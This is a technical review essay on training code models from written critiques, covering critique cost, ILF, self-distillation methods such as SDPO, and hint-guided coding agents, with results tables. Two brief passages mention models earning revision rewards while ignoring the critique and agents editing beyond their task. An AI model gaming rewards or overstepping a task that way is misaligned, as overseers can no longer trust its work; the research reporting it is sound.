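The clearest evidence that models need fewer tokens to critique code than to write it comes from an experiment OpenAI published in December 2025. Trębacz and colleagues started with comments from an earlier reviewer model that people had confirmed as correct. They ran a newer reviewer, GPT-5.1-Codex, on the same code with different token budgets. It found a large share of the serious issues using a small fraction of the tokens it took to generate the code. Larger budgets mostly reduced false alarms and made the reviewer's confidence more accurate.

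They say critiquing takes less work because finding a correct change often requires a broad search through possible solutions, while a reviewer can refute a faulty change by checking a few specific suspicions. The generator and the reviewer use the same underlying model, so the saving can't come from using a smaller, cheaper critic.

The saving was less reliable on model-written code. As the researchers cut the reviewer's token budget, its recall (the share of known issues it found) fell faster on this code than on human-written code. They suggest that model-written code may be harder to verify. If so, a developer who sets the budget by testing the reviewer on human-written code will give it too few tokens to review model-written code, which needs supervision most.

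The test set probably makes small compute budgets look better than they are, because it contains only issues that an earlier model raised and people confirmed. Any flaw that both missed is absent, and those flaws may well be the ones that take the most computation to find. A reviewer given more time also gets no credit for discovering a new flaw, because nobody has established whether the new finding is correct.

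### The cost of acting on a critique

A model given a critique still has to find the relevant code and change it. This work is part of m in the break-even sum, and it depends on how the critic presents the comments. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (Lamberti, 2026) compared two ways of requesting the same changes to programs in R, a language for statistics. One was a plain list, and the other attached each comment to a line number and quoted the code there, as reviewers do on sites such as GitHub. Seven models attempted 36 artificial tasks 13 times in each format.

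On files of more than 100 lines, anchored comments reduced the cost of an edit by 20.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 46.3% for Claude Sonnet 5. The comments made the request slightly longer, but the models wrote much shorter answers, and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. On smaller files, the models had little searching to avoid, and the longer request raised the cost by 14.1% for Opus. These figures are for requests sent directly to the model. Through the coding tool Claude Code, which adds thousands of tokens of its own instructions to each request, the savings on large files were only 5.0% for Opus and 10.5% for Sonnet.

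Four of the five smaller models in the experiment also made the requested changes correctly more often, by 9 to 31 percentage points. This raises p in the break-even calculation, so the reviewer can spend longer on each critique and still break even. Lamberti estimates that the extra effort takes about five seconds per comment, using a standard model of how long people take to point, click and type. No reviewers took part, and the estimate assumes that the reviewer has already found the flaw.

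Unlike the plain list, most of the anchored comments also contained the exact replacement code. That makes them closer to rewrites than most critiques are, and could have explained the improvement. But when a follow-up experiment gave the models the detailed wording without the anchors, correctness did not clearly improve. Adding only the quoted line to the list produced most of the benefit for two of the models. The tasks were artificial, with many similar-looking blocks of code in each file, which probably made a precise pointer unusually useful. Lamberti also developed the commenting tool used in the experiment.

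A wrong pointer was much worse than none. When Lamberti moved each anchor and its quotation five lines away from the fault, one model that had been correct 94% of the time failed every task, even though the comment still named the right code. Opus still made the right changes but generated nearly five times as many tokens. Quoted lines save a model from searching, but they can raise the cost if a programmer edits the file after the review and the comments no longer point to the right place. Lamberti recommends that tools check whether each quoted line still occurs at its anchor before passing the comment to a model.

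## How is a critique turned into training data?

Training a generator to reproduce critiques would teach it to comment on programs, so each critique first has to be turned into code. In imitation learning from language feedback (ILF), a second model does this. Chen and colleagues published the method for code in March 2023, and the journal version, *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024), added further tests. The scores are now of historical interest, but the experiment still matters because it directly compares critiques with human rewrites as sources of training data.

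### The procedure

ILF starts from a set of tasks with unit tests and has five steps:

1. The generator writes programs for each task, and the researchers keep those that fail the tests.
2. People write critiques of the failing programs.
3. A refinement model receives the task, a failing program and its critique, and writes several revised programs.
4. The researchers run the tests on these refinements and discard any that fail.
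5. The generator trains on the remaining refinements, with only the task description as input.

In the three-numbers example, the generator would train on the task description paired with the corrected program, but not on the critique or its own faulty attempt. Developers can repeat the cycle on the tasks the improved generator still fails, although Chen and colleagues ran it only once for code.

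### Why training on refinements makes sense

Let R(x, t) be 1 if program x passes the tests for task t, and 0 if it fails. ILF tries to bring the generator close to an ideal one that writes program x with probability

π*(x | t) ∝ exp(β R(x, t))

The number β controls how strongly the ideal generator favours programs that pass. If β is 5, each passing program is about 148 times as likely as each failing one. As β grows, the probability of failing programs approaches zero and all passing programs become equally likely. Chen and colleagues show that moving the generator towards this ideal amounts to ordinary imitation, which means training it on programs that the ideal generator would write so that each becomes more likely.

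Nobody can sample from the ideal generator, because that would require a model that already writes correct programs. The real generator's attempts are a poor substitute on tasks where nearly all of them fail. Critiques help because a model that revises a failing program with a good critique should produce a passing one more often than a model that just tries again.

Strictly, each refinement also needs a weight to correct for the difference between how often this process produces it and how often the ideal generator would. Nobody can calculate these weights, so Chen and colleagues assume they are roughly equal, reasoning that the human critiques are good. This assumption is generous, since a refinement model will tend to produce programs that resemble the faulty one. The derivation would also work for passing programs from any other source, including human rewrites, so it justifies training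 on correct programs but leaves open whether critiques are a good way to get them, which only an experiment can show.

### The experiment

CodeGen-Mono, a model with 6.1 billion parameters, made 30 attempts at each of the 974 tasks in MBPP and failed every time on about 321 of them. For each of these, annotators saw up to ten failing programs along with the tests. They picked one that looked easy to correct, or skipped the task if none did. They then wrote one to four sentences on what was wrong and how to fix it, without including whole lines of code, and finally rewrote the program.

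Chen and colleagues kept a sample only if they judged the critique correct and the rewrite passed all the tests and stayed fairly close to the original program. That left 195 samples.

They used 44 of these to train the refinement model, a second copy of CodeGen that learned to produce the human rewrite from the faulty program and the critique. It then made 30 attempts at each of 128 other tasks, using only the faulty programs and critiques. About 19% of its attempts passed, and 61% of the tasks had at least one passing refinement. The researchers picked one at random for each of these tasks, giving them 78 programs to train the generator.

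For comparison, the researchers trained more copies of CodeGen on other programs for the same tasks. They tested every version on 100 tasks they had held back. The last column of the table gives pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes.

| Training data | pass@1 (%) | pass@10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 59 |
| MBPP's own solutions | 22 | 63 |
| Human rewrites | 33 | 68 |
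| Refinements based on human critiques (ILF) | 36 | 68 |
| InstructGPT's critiques and refinements, one example in the prompt | 19 | 55 |
| InstructGPT's critiques and refinements, two examples in the prompt | 25 | 59 |

InstructGPT was an early OpenAI model that followed written instructions. ILF had the highest pass@1. Training on the benchmark's own solutions made the generator slightly worse at single attempts.

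### Did the refinement model use the critiques?

A refinement can pass the tests even if the model ignored the critique. To check for this, Chen and colleagues shuffled the critiques, pairing each program with a critique of a different one. They tested the original CodeGen, before any training on rewrites. Its pass@10 was 13.8% with the right critique and 4.0% with an unrelated one. The content of the critiques clearly helped, although the model was still bad at using them.

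Training on the 44 rewrites raised pass@10 from 13.8% to 47%. Some of that improvement may have come from practice on MBPP tasks rather than from better use of critiques. Shuffling the critiques again after training, or removing them, would have separated the two effects, but Chen and colleagues report no such test for code. An unsigned to-do list headed "'Learning from natural language feedback' review responses" appears to be a draft reply to the journal's reviewers. It includes the test without critiques, marked "Only if time permits".

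The paper compares the refinement model's 61% with 0% for the original CodeGen, but this comparison exaggerates the difference. The researchers chose these tasks because CodeGen had failed them 30 times, and a model that solves a task in 2% of its attempts has a 55% chance of failing 30 times in a row. It would then have a 45% chance of solving that task at least once in the next 30 attempts. But retries alone probably don't explain most of the 61%, because only 0.4% of single attempts passed with unrelated critiques, and at that rate 30 attempts would solve at most about 11% of the tasks.

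Even that estimate may be too low for a model that starts afresh, because a faulty program in the prompt can hurt performance. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compares self-repair with giving the model the original task again. Models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters did worse when they could see their failed program, apparently because they made small edits to it instead of trying another approach. The two methods tied at 7 billion parameters. Any new test of ILF should therefore include fresh attempts at the task as a control.

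Success also fell steadily as the number of bugs described in the critique rose. This may be partly because programs with more bugs are harder to repair, regardless of the critique. Chen and colleagues suggest splitting a long critique into steps and having the model handle them one at a time. If the model is struggling to use the critique, ILF may do worst on the large repairs that make critiques worthwhile.

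### Did a person have to write them?

InstructGPT's critiques were often poor. One task was to count the letters whose position in a word matches their position in the alphabet, such as a "b" in second place. CodeGen's program counted capital letters instead. The human critic explained the mistake and proposed two changes, while InstructGPT wrote "Great job!" Chen and colleagues inspected 50 human critiques and 50 from InstructGPT, all of programs that had failed their tests. InstructGPT found nothing to correct in 14% of the programs it critiqued, and another 8% of its critiques were irrelevant. Human critiques covered 1.8 bugs on average, compared with 1.1 for InstructGPT's.

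The scores in the table don't isolate the effect of these differences, because InstructGPT wrote the refinements as well as the critiques. Its refinements were often correct even when its critiques were wrong. The researchers also had InstructGPT work on 50, 100 and 200 tasks, and trained CodeGen only on the refinements that passed their tests. More tasks helped a little, but scores stayed below ILF's. Since all of these programs had passed, ILF's advantage must have come from something else, such as which tasks the programs covered or how closely they resembled CodeGen's own code.

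Chen and colleagues expected the gap between human and model critics to narrow as models improved, and models have since become much better critics of code. For example, Xie, Chen and colleagues trained critics that raised the pass rates even of generators stronger than the critics themselves (*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The poor results for InstructGPT therefore have little bearing on current models.

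### Are refinements better than human rewrites?

ILF beats human rewrites by 3 points on a test of 100 tasks, which is equivalent to three tasks going from never solved to always solved. Chen and colleagues give no margin of error. If the 100 tasks are treated as a random sample, the standard error of a 36% score could be as high as 4.8 points. Comparing two models on the same tasks is more precise than that figure suggests, but a second training run could also have given a different result. The 14-point lead over MBPP's solutions is much less likely to be due to chance.

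The journal version also makes the lead look accidental. Chen and colleagues replaced the trained refinement model with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were given the human critiques and two worked examples. The resulting generators had a pass@1 of 34% and 32%, compared with 33% for training on human rewrites. The researchers call all these versions comparable to training on rewrites. ILF can therefore work without a refinement model trained on dozens of human rewrites. However, GPT-4 may have been able to solve many of these beginner exercises unaided, so the result doesn't show that it needed the critiques.

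A tie would still favor critiques if they took less work, but the comparison doesn't measure the work fairly. Each method trains the generator on 78 programs. To get its 78, ILF used critiques of 128 programs, plus the 44 samples that trained the refinement model. Chen and colleagues count only 122 critiques because they leave out the 50 that led to no passing refinement. People had already written passing rewrites for all 128 tasks, but the researchers set 50 aside to keep the training sets the same size. A generator trained on all 128 might have scored above 33%.

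The researchers tuned the training settings separately for the other methods, but gave ILF the settings that had worked best for MBPP's solutions, so ILF's score is unlikely to be due to favourable tuning.

The choice of samples is a more serious problem for using ILF for oversight. Every critique in the experiment came from someone who had also written a passing rewrite of the same program, because the researchers discarded the other samples. The annotators could also see the tests. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn from critiques by people who can fix the code, but not whether it can learn from people who notice a flaw they can't fix.

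### How much did the tests contribute?

The refinement model made 3,840 attempts at the 128 tasks, and about four in five failed. The human critics suggested what to change, but the unit tests determined which programs could be used for training. Without the tests, most of the training programs would have been wrong.

Tests don't check some qualities, such as readability. The companion experiment on summaries gives some idea of how ILF works without tests. Scheurer and colleagues had a language model write five refinements of each summary, then choose the one that best followed the critique. Human evaluators preferred its choice to a random refinement 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They preferred the longest refinement to a random one 65% of the time. A filter this weak would let many faulty programs through, although a current model would presumably be a better judge.

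ILF's developers also hoped that it might be safer than RLHF. Their post *Imitation learning from language feedback* argues that written feedback can guide how a model reaches its answer, whereas the usual preference labels convey only a single choice. The code experiment doesn't test this idea, because the critics commented on finished programs and test results alone determined which refinements entered the training data.

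### Staying close to what the model already writes

The most surprising result in the table is that training on MBPP's own solutions lowered pass@1, to 22%, even though these programs are correct and cover the same tasks as the refinements. Chen and colleagues suspect that the programs were too unlike the code CodeGen would normally write. To check, they measured each program's perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. A perplexity of 100 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely ones.

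MBPP's solutions, the refinements and the human rewrites had broadly similar perplexities, but more of MBPP's solutions had perplexities above 100. Chen and colleagues conclude that the refinements were probably easier to learn from because the model had to change less. Refinements also correct the model's own mistakes, while an MBPP solution may mostly teach it a different style.

If this explanation is right, much of the benefit came from starting with the model's own program. The human rewrites started there too, and the annotators were told to change as little as possible. Closeness to the model's program can therefore explain why both refinements and rewrites did better than MBPP's solutions, but not why critiques would do better than rewrites.

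The summary experiment gave a similar result. After training on 5,000 examples, GPT-3 produced summaries that evaluators preferred to human ones 31.3% of the time if it had learned from refinements, and 28.9% of the time if it had learned from human-written summaries. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the difference is small, even though evaluators generally considered the human summaries better than the refinements. Chen and colleagues found that the model could imitate the refinements more accurately than the human summaries.

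In *Projected Distillation*, Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues (2026) tested closeness much more directly on newer models. They trained Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B on problems in mathematics, science, coding and tool use that the models had failed in all 16 attempts. A larger model received each failed attempt and the correct answer, and made the smallest edit that would fix the attempt. The smaller model was then trained to prefer the corrected passages to its own mistakes, and was trained on any correct answers it had produced itself.

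When the researchers replaced the minimal corrections with standard solutions, the models lost more of their existing ability. Retention, a measure based on accuracy on other problems from the same benchmark, fell from 0.916 to 0.744. Deshmukh and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how far a model's performance can fall short after this kind of training. Doubling the length of an answer doubles this limit for small edits and quadruples it for full replacements.

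This supports Chen and colleagues' explanation of their result, but it does not replicate ILF, because no one wrote critiques and the editing model could see the correct answer. The evidence for code is also limited, since no method taught OLMo to solve an appreciable number of the hard problems on the only coding benchmark.

The researchers also found that corrections worked well only if they kept making new ones as the model changed. With a fixed set, the benefit collapsed, presumably because the model no longer made the mistakes that the corrections addressed. If the same holds for critiques, ILF would require people to write new ones for every round of training, and the cost comparison with rewrites would have to include all the rounds.

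### A negative result that isn't one

Chen and colleagues mention an apparently contrary result from Anthropic. They write that Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a code model with natural language feedback and found that this improved it no more than prompting did. This would be an important objection to ILF if the Anthropic team had trained the model on critiques of code.

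But the experiment tested whether training a model to be a helpful and harmless assistant would damage its coding. Bai and colleagues took models already trained on Python code and gave them ordinary RLHF, based on people's preferences between replies in conversation. The conversations contained hardly any code, and most of the raters probably knew little about programming.

On HumanEval, a benchmark in which the model completes Python functions from a description, RLHF made the smaller models worse and the larger ones modestly better. The original code model did slightly better than the RLHF models when its prompt included a couple of code examples. When the prompt contained buggy code, RLHF gave no advantage. These results show that a model learns little about programming from preferences about conversation, but they are not evidence against training it on critiques of its programs.

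### What came after ILF

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison between human critiques and human rewrites on a model from 2025 or 2026. Researchers still train models on corrected failures, but they have mostly replaced the human critic. *RefineCoder* (2025) describes code models that improve over several rounds of training on critiques and refinements written by models. In one test, GPT-4o read a faulty program and its test results and suggested improvements as a human reviewer would. The trained model repaired its code better with these suggestions than with the test results alone, so at least in this case the written explanation helped even though tests were available.

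Other methods do not need a separate refinement. In *self-distillation*, a model learns to produce unaided what it would produce with extra information. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter et al., 2026), a model attempts a task and then receives feedback, such as an error message or a correct solution from another attempt. The model reassesses each token of its original answer given this feedback, and training moves it towards the revised probabilities. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of self-distillation, lists human critiques alongside compiler errors and failed tests as feedback that such methods can use. In principle, a critique could therefore train a generator even if no model had turned it into a passing program.

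*Failed Rollouts Still Teach* (2026) uses no critiques. When a model fails a task, the method retrieves a program that has already passed the tests and uses it as the training target, so it needs only pass-or-fail results and a store of correct programs. For tasks with good tests, methods like this one are now an alternative to human critiques, as rewrites are.

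## Do critiques teach more than a pass-or-fail score?

With only pass-or-fail scores, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Such groups are common on hard tasks. If a model solves a task in 2% of its attempts, 85% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. A critique of any of those failed attempts could identify the mistake.

In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding a model for the share of tests its program passes did not reliably beat pass-or-fail rewards with GRPO and similar methods. A program can pass nine tests out of ten with an approach that could never pass the tenth, so a higher score doesn't always mean that the program is closer to being correct. Training on several partly correct programs for the same problem can also produce updates that cancel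 out. A more detailed score seems to help little without some indication of what to change.

Critiques provide that indication, but Song and colleagues found that practice at revising mostly improves second attempts. A model can even earn the reward for a good second attempt while ignoring the critique. A training method therefore has to use the critique to improve the model's first attempt at the task.

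### Two ways to learn from a critique

Song and colleagues developed two methods for this. In the first, a form of self-distillation, the model attempts a task, receives a critique and writes a second attempt. Training then adjusts the probability that the model produces that second attempt when given only the original task. ILF is similar but trains the model to imitate only the revisions that pass. Song and colleagues' method also trains the model to avoid the failed revisions, which worked better than only imitating the correct ones.

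To decide how strongly to reinforce each second attempt, training has to compare its reward with some baseline. GRPO would normally use the average of the group, which in this case means the other second attempts. If each of N second attempts succeeds with probability p, they all get the same result with probability

p^N + (1 − p)^N

With a success rate of 0.95 and groups of eight, about 66% of groups give no signal. At a success rate of 0.99, 92% give none. More helpful critiques raise the success rate, so the model learns less from them.

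Song and colleagues therefore take the baseline from the first attempts:

A_i = R(second attempt i) − average R of the first attempts

If two of the eight first attempts succeed, the baseline is 0.25. Each successful second attempt then gets +0.75, even if all eight second attempts succeed. When critiques work well, the signal shrinks only as the model starts to get the answer right without a critique, which is the goal of training.

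In principle, each second attempt also needs a weight, because the model wrote it after seeing the critique and might rarely have written it otherwise. The weight is the product of one probability ratio per token. If every ratio were 0.98, a 500-token answer would have a weight of about 1/24,000. Weights this extreme made training unstable, and the models did better without weighting, although omitting it introduces some bias.

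The second method adds critique prediction to ordinary reinforcement learning. The model reads a task and its own attempt, and training makes each token of the critic's actual comment more likely. Song and colleagues use a simplified mathematical model of training to explain why learning to comment might improve the answers. In this model, if only a share ε of attempts succeeds, a learner that relies on rewards needs on the order of 1/ε attempts to estimate even one component of an update reliably, or about a hundred at a success rate of 1%. Critiques are available for failed attempts too, so the model can learn about parts of the task that its rare successes reveal little about.

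### Results on puzzles, mathematics and writing

In the experiments, Llama-3.1-8B learned from critiques by Qwen3-235B, a model with almost 30 times as many parameters. The table gives scores for first attempts made after training, without any critique. The scores are percentages, except for LitBench, a story-writing test scored from 1 to 10.

| Test | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Self-distillation | Predicting critiques |
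|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix (puzzles) | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| LitBench | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Both methods more than doubled GRPO's scores on two of the puzzles. The gains in mathematics were small. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so three percentage points there is about one problem. Practice at revising generally didn't improve first attempts, but on Binary Matrix, ordinary training on two attempts raised first-attempt scores to 95%.

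To test whether the content of the critiques mattered, the researchers replaced each one with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. Self-distillation then did worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500, so the critiques taught the model more than whether its answers were correct. But the critic was a much stronger model, and some of the benefit may have come from its comments passing on knowledge of how to solve the tasks. None of the tasks involved writing code.

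For code, *Critique-Coder* (2025) describes something close to the second method. Its model spends part of its training writing critiques of programs and earns rewards when they are correct. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 59.0% on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, 2.4 points more than with reinforcement learning alone. Training only on critiques was worse than reinforcement learning alone. This suggests that practice writing critiques can make a model slightly better at programming, but the model never received a critique of its own code.

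### Learning from error messages

Most of the evidence on code comes from methods that use the output of tests. Self-Distillation Policy Optimisation (SDPO), the method in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, has the model reassess each token of its program in the light of the feedback. The advantage of token t is

A_t = log [ P(token t | task, feedback, earlier tokens) / P(token t | task, earlier tokens) ]

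In the paper's example, a user asks Qwen3-8B for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `list(range(1, n + 1))` and the feedback is "Don't include n." Given this feedback, the model assigns a lower probability to the part of its program that sets the end of the range and almost the same probability as before to the rest. GRPO would have penalised every token equally.

That comment is a critique in plain English, but the feedback in the coding experiments was test and error output rather than a critic's writing. For example, the model might see "division by zero" with the line number and the input that triggered it. When another attempt at the same task had passed, the model saw that program instead.

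On 131 problems from LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. It also matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. A third method, close to ILF, trained the model to imitate only the passing programs it wrote with feedback in view, and reached 42.7%. The models practised on the same problems they were scored on, with half of the tests held back. This is fair to all three methods, but the scores don't indicate how well the models would do on new problems.

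SDPO's advantage over GRPO depended on model size. Among Qwen3 models, it was slight at 0.6 billion parameters and large at 8 billion. Among the older Qwen2.5 models, SDPO beat GRPO at 7 billion but did worse at 1.5 billion. A small model is worse at working out what an error message implies for its program, so the revised probabilities are less reliable. Mixing in some of GRPO's signal helped the 0.6-billion-parameter model but slightly hurt the largest one.

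The researchers also varied the extra information the model saw. The middle column below gives its accuracy with that information, before any training. The last column gives its accuracy without it, after 60 training steps.

| Information provided | Accuracy with it, before training (%) | Accuracy without it, after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Error output | 32.5 | 39.9 |
| A passing program from another attempt | 42.4 | 42.6 |
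| Both kinds | 42.5 | 48.3 |
| Both kinds and the model's own failed program | 39.3 | 44.5 |

With error output alone, the model scored slightly below GRPO's 41.2%, though GRPO's score comes from a longer run. Much of SDPO's lead therefore depends on combining error output with the model's own correct programs. The two probably complement each other because a passing program is available only for tasks the model sometimes solves, while error output is available for tasks it never solves, where GRPO learns nothing. Adding the failed program lowered the score because the model then tended to repeat it.

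### Teaching the model to read feedback

SDPO trains the model to write better programs but never directly trains it to interpret feedback. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* that this limits learning, because the feedback helps less and less as the model absorbs the easy corrections. Their method alternates between two steps. In the first, the model sees attempts together with their feedback and learns to assign higher probability to the successful ones. In the second, it learns to give the same probabilities without feedback that it now gives with feedback. The first step runs once for every five runs of the second, and training takes 30% to 55% longer than with SDPO.

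On the same LiveCodeBench problems, the new method brought Qwen3-8B to 49.62%, compared with 47.33% for SDPO and 45.61% for GRPO. The lead over SDPO is equivalent to three problems out of 131. GRPO also did much better here than in the original SDPO experiment, so SDPO's lead over it shrank from 7.6 points to 1.7. SDPO's advantage evidently depends a good deal on how well the researchers set up GRPO.

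Li, Nijkamp and colleagues tested written critiques only on science questions. When the model had no successful attempt to compare with a failed one, it wrote a critique of the failed one. With these critiques, Qwen3-8B averaged 78.1% under the new method and 74.9% under SDPO, compared with 73.1% under GRPO, which used no critiques. A model can therefore learn from critiques it writes itself, at least on science questions.

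The same paper reports two failures. Models that had not yet learned to follow instructions fell to scores near zero under SDPO, and the new method only delayed the decline. GRPO also remained better in mathematics. The researchers suspect that imprecise feedback does more damage there because self-distillation pushes the model towards a particular next token at every step, including steps where the feedback has misled it. If they are right, a wrong critique could do more harm in this kind of training than in ILF, where unit tests filter out the programs that a bad critique produces.

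### Evidence that feedback adds little

*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (Barnes, 2026) tested SDPO on KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast GPU programs. The score was the share of programs that were both correct and faster than a reference version. A 120-billion-parameter model averaged 26.3% with feedback on compilation, correctness and speed, and 30.4% without it.

The experiment covered only five tasks and three training runs. Scores with feedback ranged from 18.8% to 35.6%, a much wider spread than the gap between the averages, although the version without feedback scored higher in all three runs. Training of any kind achieved little. In the one run with a published starting score, the model began at 37.5% and ended at 35.6% with feedback and 38.8% without it. GRPO averaged 30.6%.

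There were also few errors left for the feedback to explain, because 98.4% of the model's programs were already correct after earlier training. The remaining difficulty was mostly speed, and a timing shows that a program is slow but not why. A critique pointing out a wasteful pattern of memory access might have been more useful, but Barnes didn't test written critiques. The result is a reason to doubt that more feedback always helps, but it is little evidence about critiques.

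*Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) poses a more serious challenge because its method produced large gains without critiques, error messages or model solutions. The researchers first had a model revise its failed answers, telling it only that they were wrong, and trained it on 6,000 examples in which the revision succeeded. The improved reviser then gave token-by-token guidance on the model's first attempts, much as in SDPO. Qwen3-4B-Instruct rose from 61.8% to 82.6% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 62.6% when trained with GRPO on the same questions.

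This seems to contradict Song and colleagues' finding that their model learned much less when it received only a pass-or-fail score. The results may differ because of how the reviser was trained. Before that training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct gained only 1.1 points on competition mathematics by revising its answers, compared with 5.0 points afterwards. A model that has learned to find its own mistakes may need a critic less. To measure what critiques add, researchers would have to compare them with a pass-or-fail score given to a model that has already been trained to revise.

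### Predicting the benefit before training

He, Sieber and Saponati (2026), in *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback*, found a cheap way to estimate how much a model will learn from a given kind of feedback. They measured how much more accurate the model became when it could see the extra information, before any training. This initial gap predicted the improvement after training closely. For Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench, the fitted line was

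final improvement ≈ 1.49 × initial gap

If showing the model some feedback raises its accuracy by 10 points, training on that feedback should raise its unaided accuracy by about 15 points. The improvement can exceed the initial 10 points because training also makes the model better at using feedback.

The line fitted six kinds of information, including error output, error output plus a correct solution from another attempt, and hints a language model extracted from a correct solution. On this account, the value of a critique or a correct solution as feedback depends only on how much it helps the model when the model can see it. The line explained 95% of the variation for Qwen3-8B. The line for Olmo-3-7B was less than half as steep, so a developer would have to fit a new one for each model family.

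The figures from the SDPO experiment allow a rough check of the law. Before training, error output raised accuracy by 4.6 points and a passing program raised it by 14.5. From these figures, the law predicts gains of about 7 points for error output and 21 for a passing program, but the actual gains were 12.0 and 14.7. The prediction for the two combined was much closer, at about 21 points against an actual 20.4. The two papers used different training settings, but the mismatch suggests that the law may underestimate the value of feedback on tasks the model can't yet solve.

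### Written guidance for coding agents

Critiques should matter more for agents, which work on a whole software project and may take hundreds of steps before any test runs. A final pass or fail then gives little sign of which step went wrong. *Agent-RLVR* (Da, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent based on Qwen-2.5-72B with written guidance on 817 real software tasks. Whenever the agent failed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a hint with three parts: a plan, an explanation of what to fix given the error, and the files and places to change. The agent then tried again with the hint. Training on pairs of attempts at the same task taught the agent to prefer the one that passed.

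On SWE-bench Verified, a set of human-checked real software issues, the agent improved from 9.4% to 22.4%. The same training without guided attempts reached 19.8%, so most of the improvement didn't come from the hints. The remaining 2.6 points are smaller than the 3.6-point margin the paper gives for the final score. With 32 attempts per task, the gap widened to 4.2 points (38.4% against 34.2%).

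The hints were also unusually well informed, because Claude could see the correct patch when it wrote them. Even so, the average number of tasks the agent solved rose only from 138 to 165 out of 817. The agent evidently couldn't use most of the hints, even though they indicated where to look.

An agent trained simply to imitate successful runs scored 16.8% when those runs included guided ones, compared with 20.8% when all of them were unguided. Da and colleagues suspect that the agent came to depend too much on the hints in its instructions. ILF avoids this by removing the critique before training, but a long run contains many decisions that make sense only to someone who has read the hint. An agent that imitates them may learn to go straight to a file without learning how to find it.

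*OPRD* (Luo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) uses written reminders without direct imitation. After a failed run, the system writes one general reminder based on the final tests, and specific reminders for steps where the agent ignored or misread information. A copy of the model reads the reminders and reassesses the agent's original steps, and the agent learns to match the copy's probabilities. The copy sees each specific reminder only for the step after the relevant information appeared, so that the reminder doesn't distort later decisions. The researchers discard reminders that give away the correct patch, so the remaining ones are closer to ordinary critiques than Claude's hints were.

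After training with reminders about its own failures, an agent based on Qwen3.5-4B solved 11.3 percentage points more tasks than the original model, averaged over three versions of SWE-bench. On a separate set of 200 tasks, errors such as ignoring tool messages or editing beyond the task fell from 446 to 222. But the reminders about its own failures account for only part of the 11.3-point gain, because the agent had already been trained on 8,000 successful runs and 2,000 examples of following reminders.

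Cursor has used a similar method in a commercial product. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the company trained its coding model with short written hints at the point of a mistake. If the model called a tool that didn't exist, for example, the hint listed the available tools, and training changed the model's behaviour for that step only. Cursor also used hints to improve coding style and communication, which unit tests can't measure. The company gives no figures for how much the hints contributed.

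### What a critic adds to an error message

Once tests exist, error messages take almost no extra effort to produce, so a critique of failing code is worth writing only if it teaches the generator more than they do. None of these experiments measures that directly. Song and colleagues compared critiques with a bare verdict, but not on code. SDPO and its successor trained models on code, but used test output as feedback instead of critiques. Da and colleagues used written guidance on code, but compared it with no guidance at all, and their critic had seen the answer.

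For the three-numbers program, a failed test would show the list 4, 0, 9, −2, 6, the expected answer 19 and the actual answer 2. A strong model could probably work out from this that the program should have excluded zero and negative numbers. A weaker model might need a critique to identify the mistake, but weaker models are also worse at using feedback. Critiques may therefore help most when the generator can't diagnose a failure from the test output but can fix it after reading an explanation. They can also cover faults that no test detects, although SDPO's results provide no evidence about those.

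The method of He, Sieber and Saponati suggests a first test that requires no training. One could show a model its failed programs with the test output, then add a critique that doesn't reveal the solution, and measure how much more often the model succeeds. If the critique doesn't help when the model can read it, their law predicts that training on it won't help either.

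## How is a model trained to write useful critiques of code?

When language models first began to repair their own programs, poor critiques often held them back. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* by giving GPT-4 better critiques, written by 16 programmers. They used 40 programs that had failed their tests. GPT-4 had written these programs for APPS, a collection of exercises ranging from introductory to competition level. Each program received two critiques from different programmers and two from GPT-4. GPT-4 then attempted 25 repairs per critique, or 2,000 using the programmers' critiques and 2,000 using its own.

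| Difficulty | Repairs that passed with GPT-4's critiques (%) | Repairs that passed with human critiques (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6 | 62.2 |
| Interview | 19.3 | 45.7 |
| Competition | 3.7 | 14.7 |
| All | 33.3 | 52.6 |

With human critiques, GPT-4's repairs were 1.58 times as likely to pass overall and four times as likely on competition problems. Only two of the 80 human critiques contained more than a single statement of code, so GPT-4 wasn't simply copying the programmers' code.

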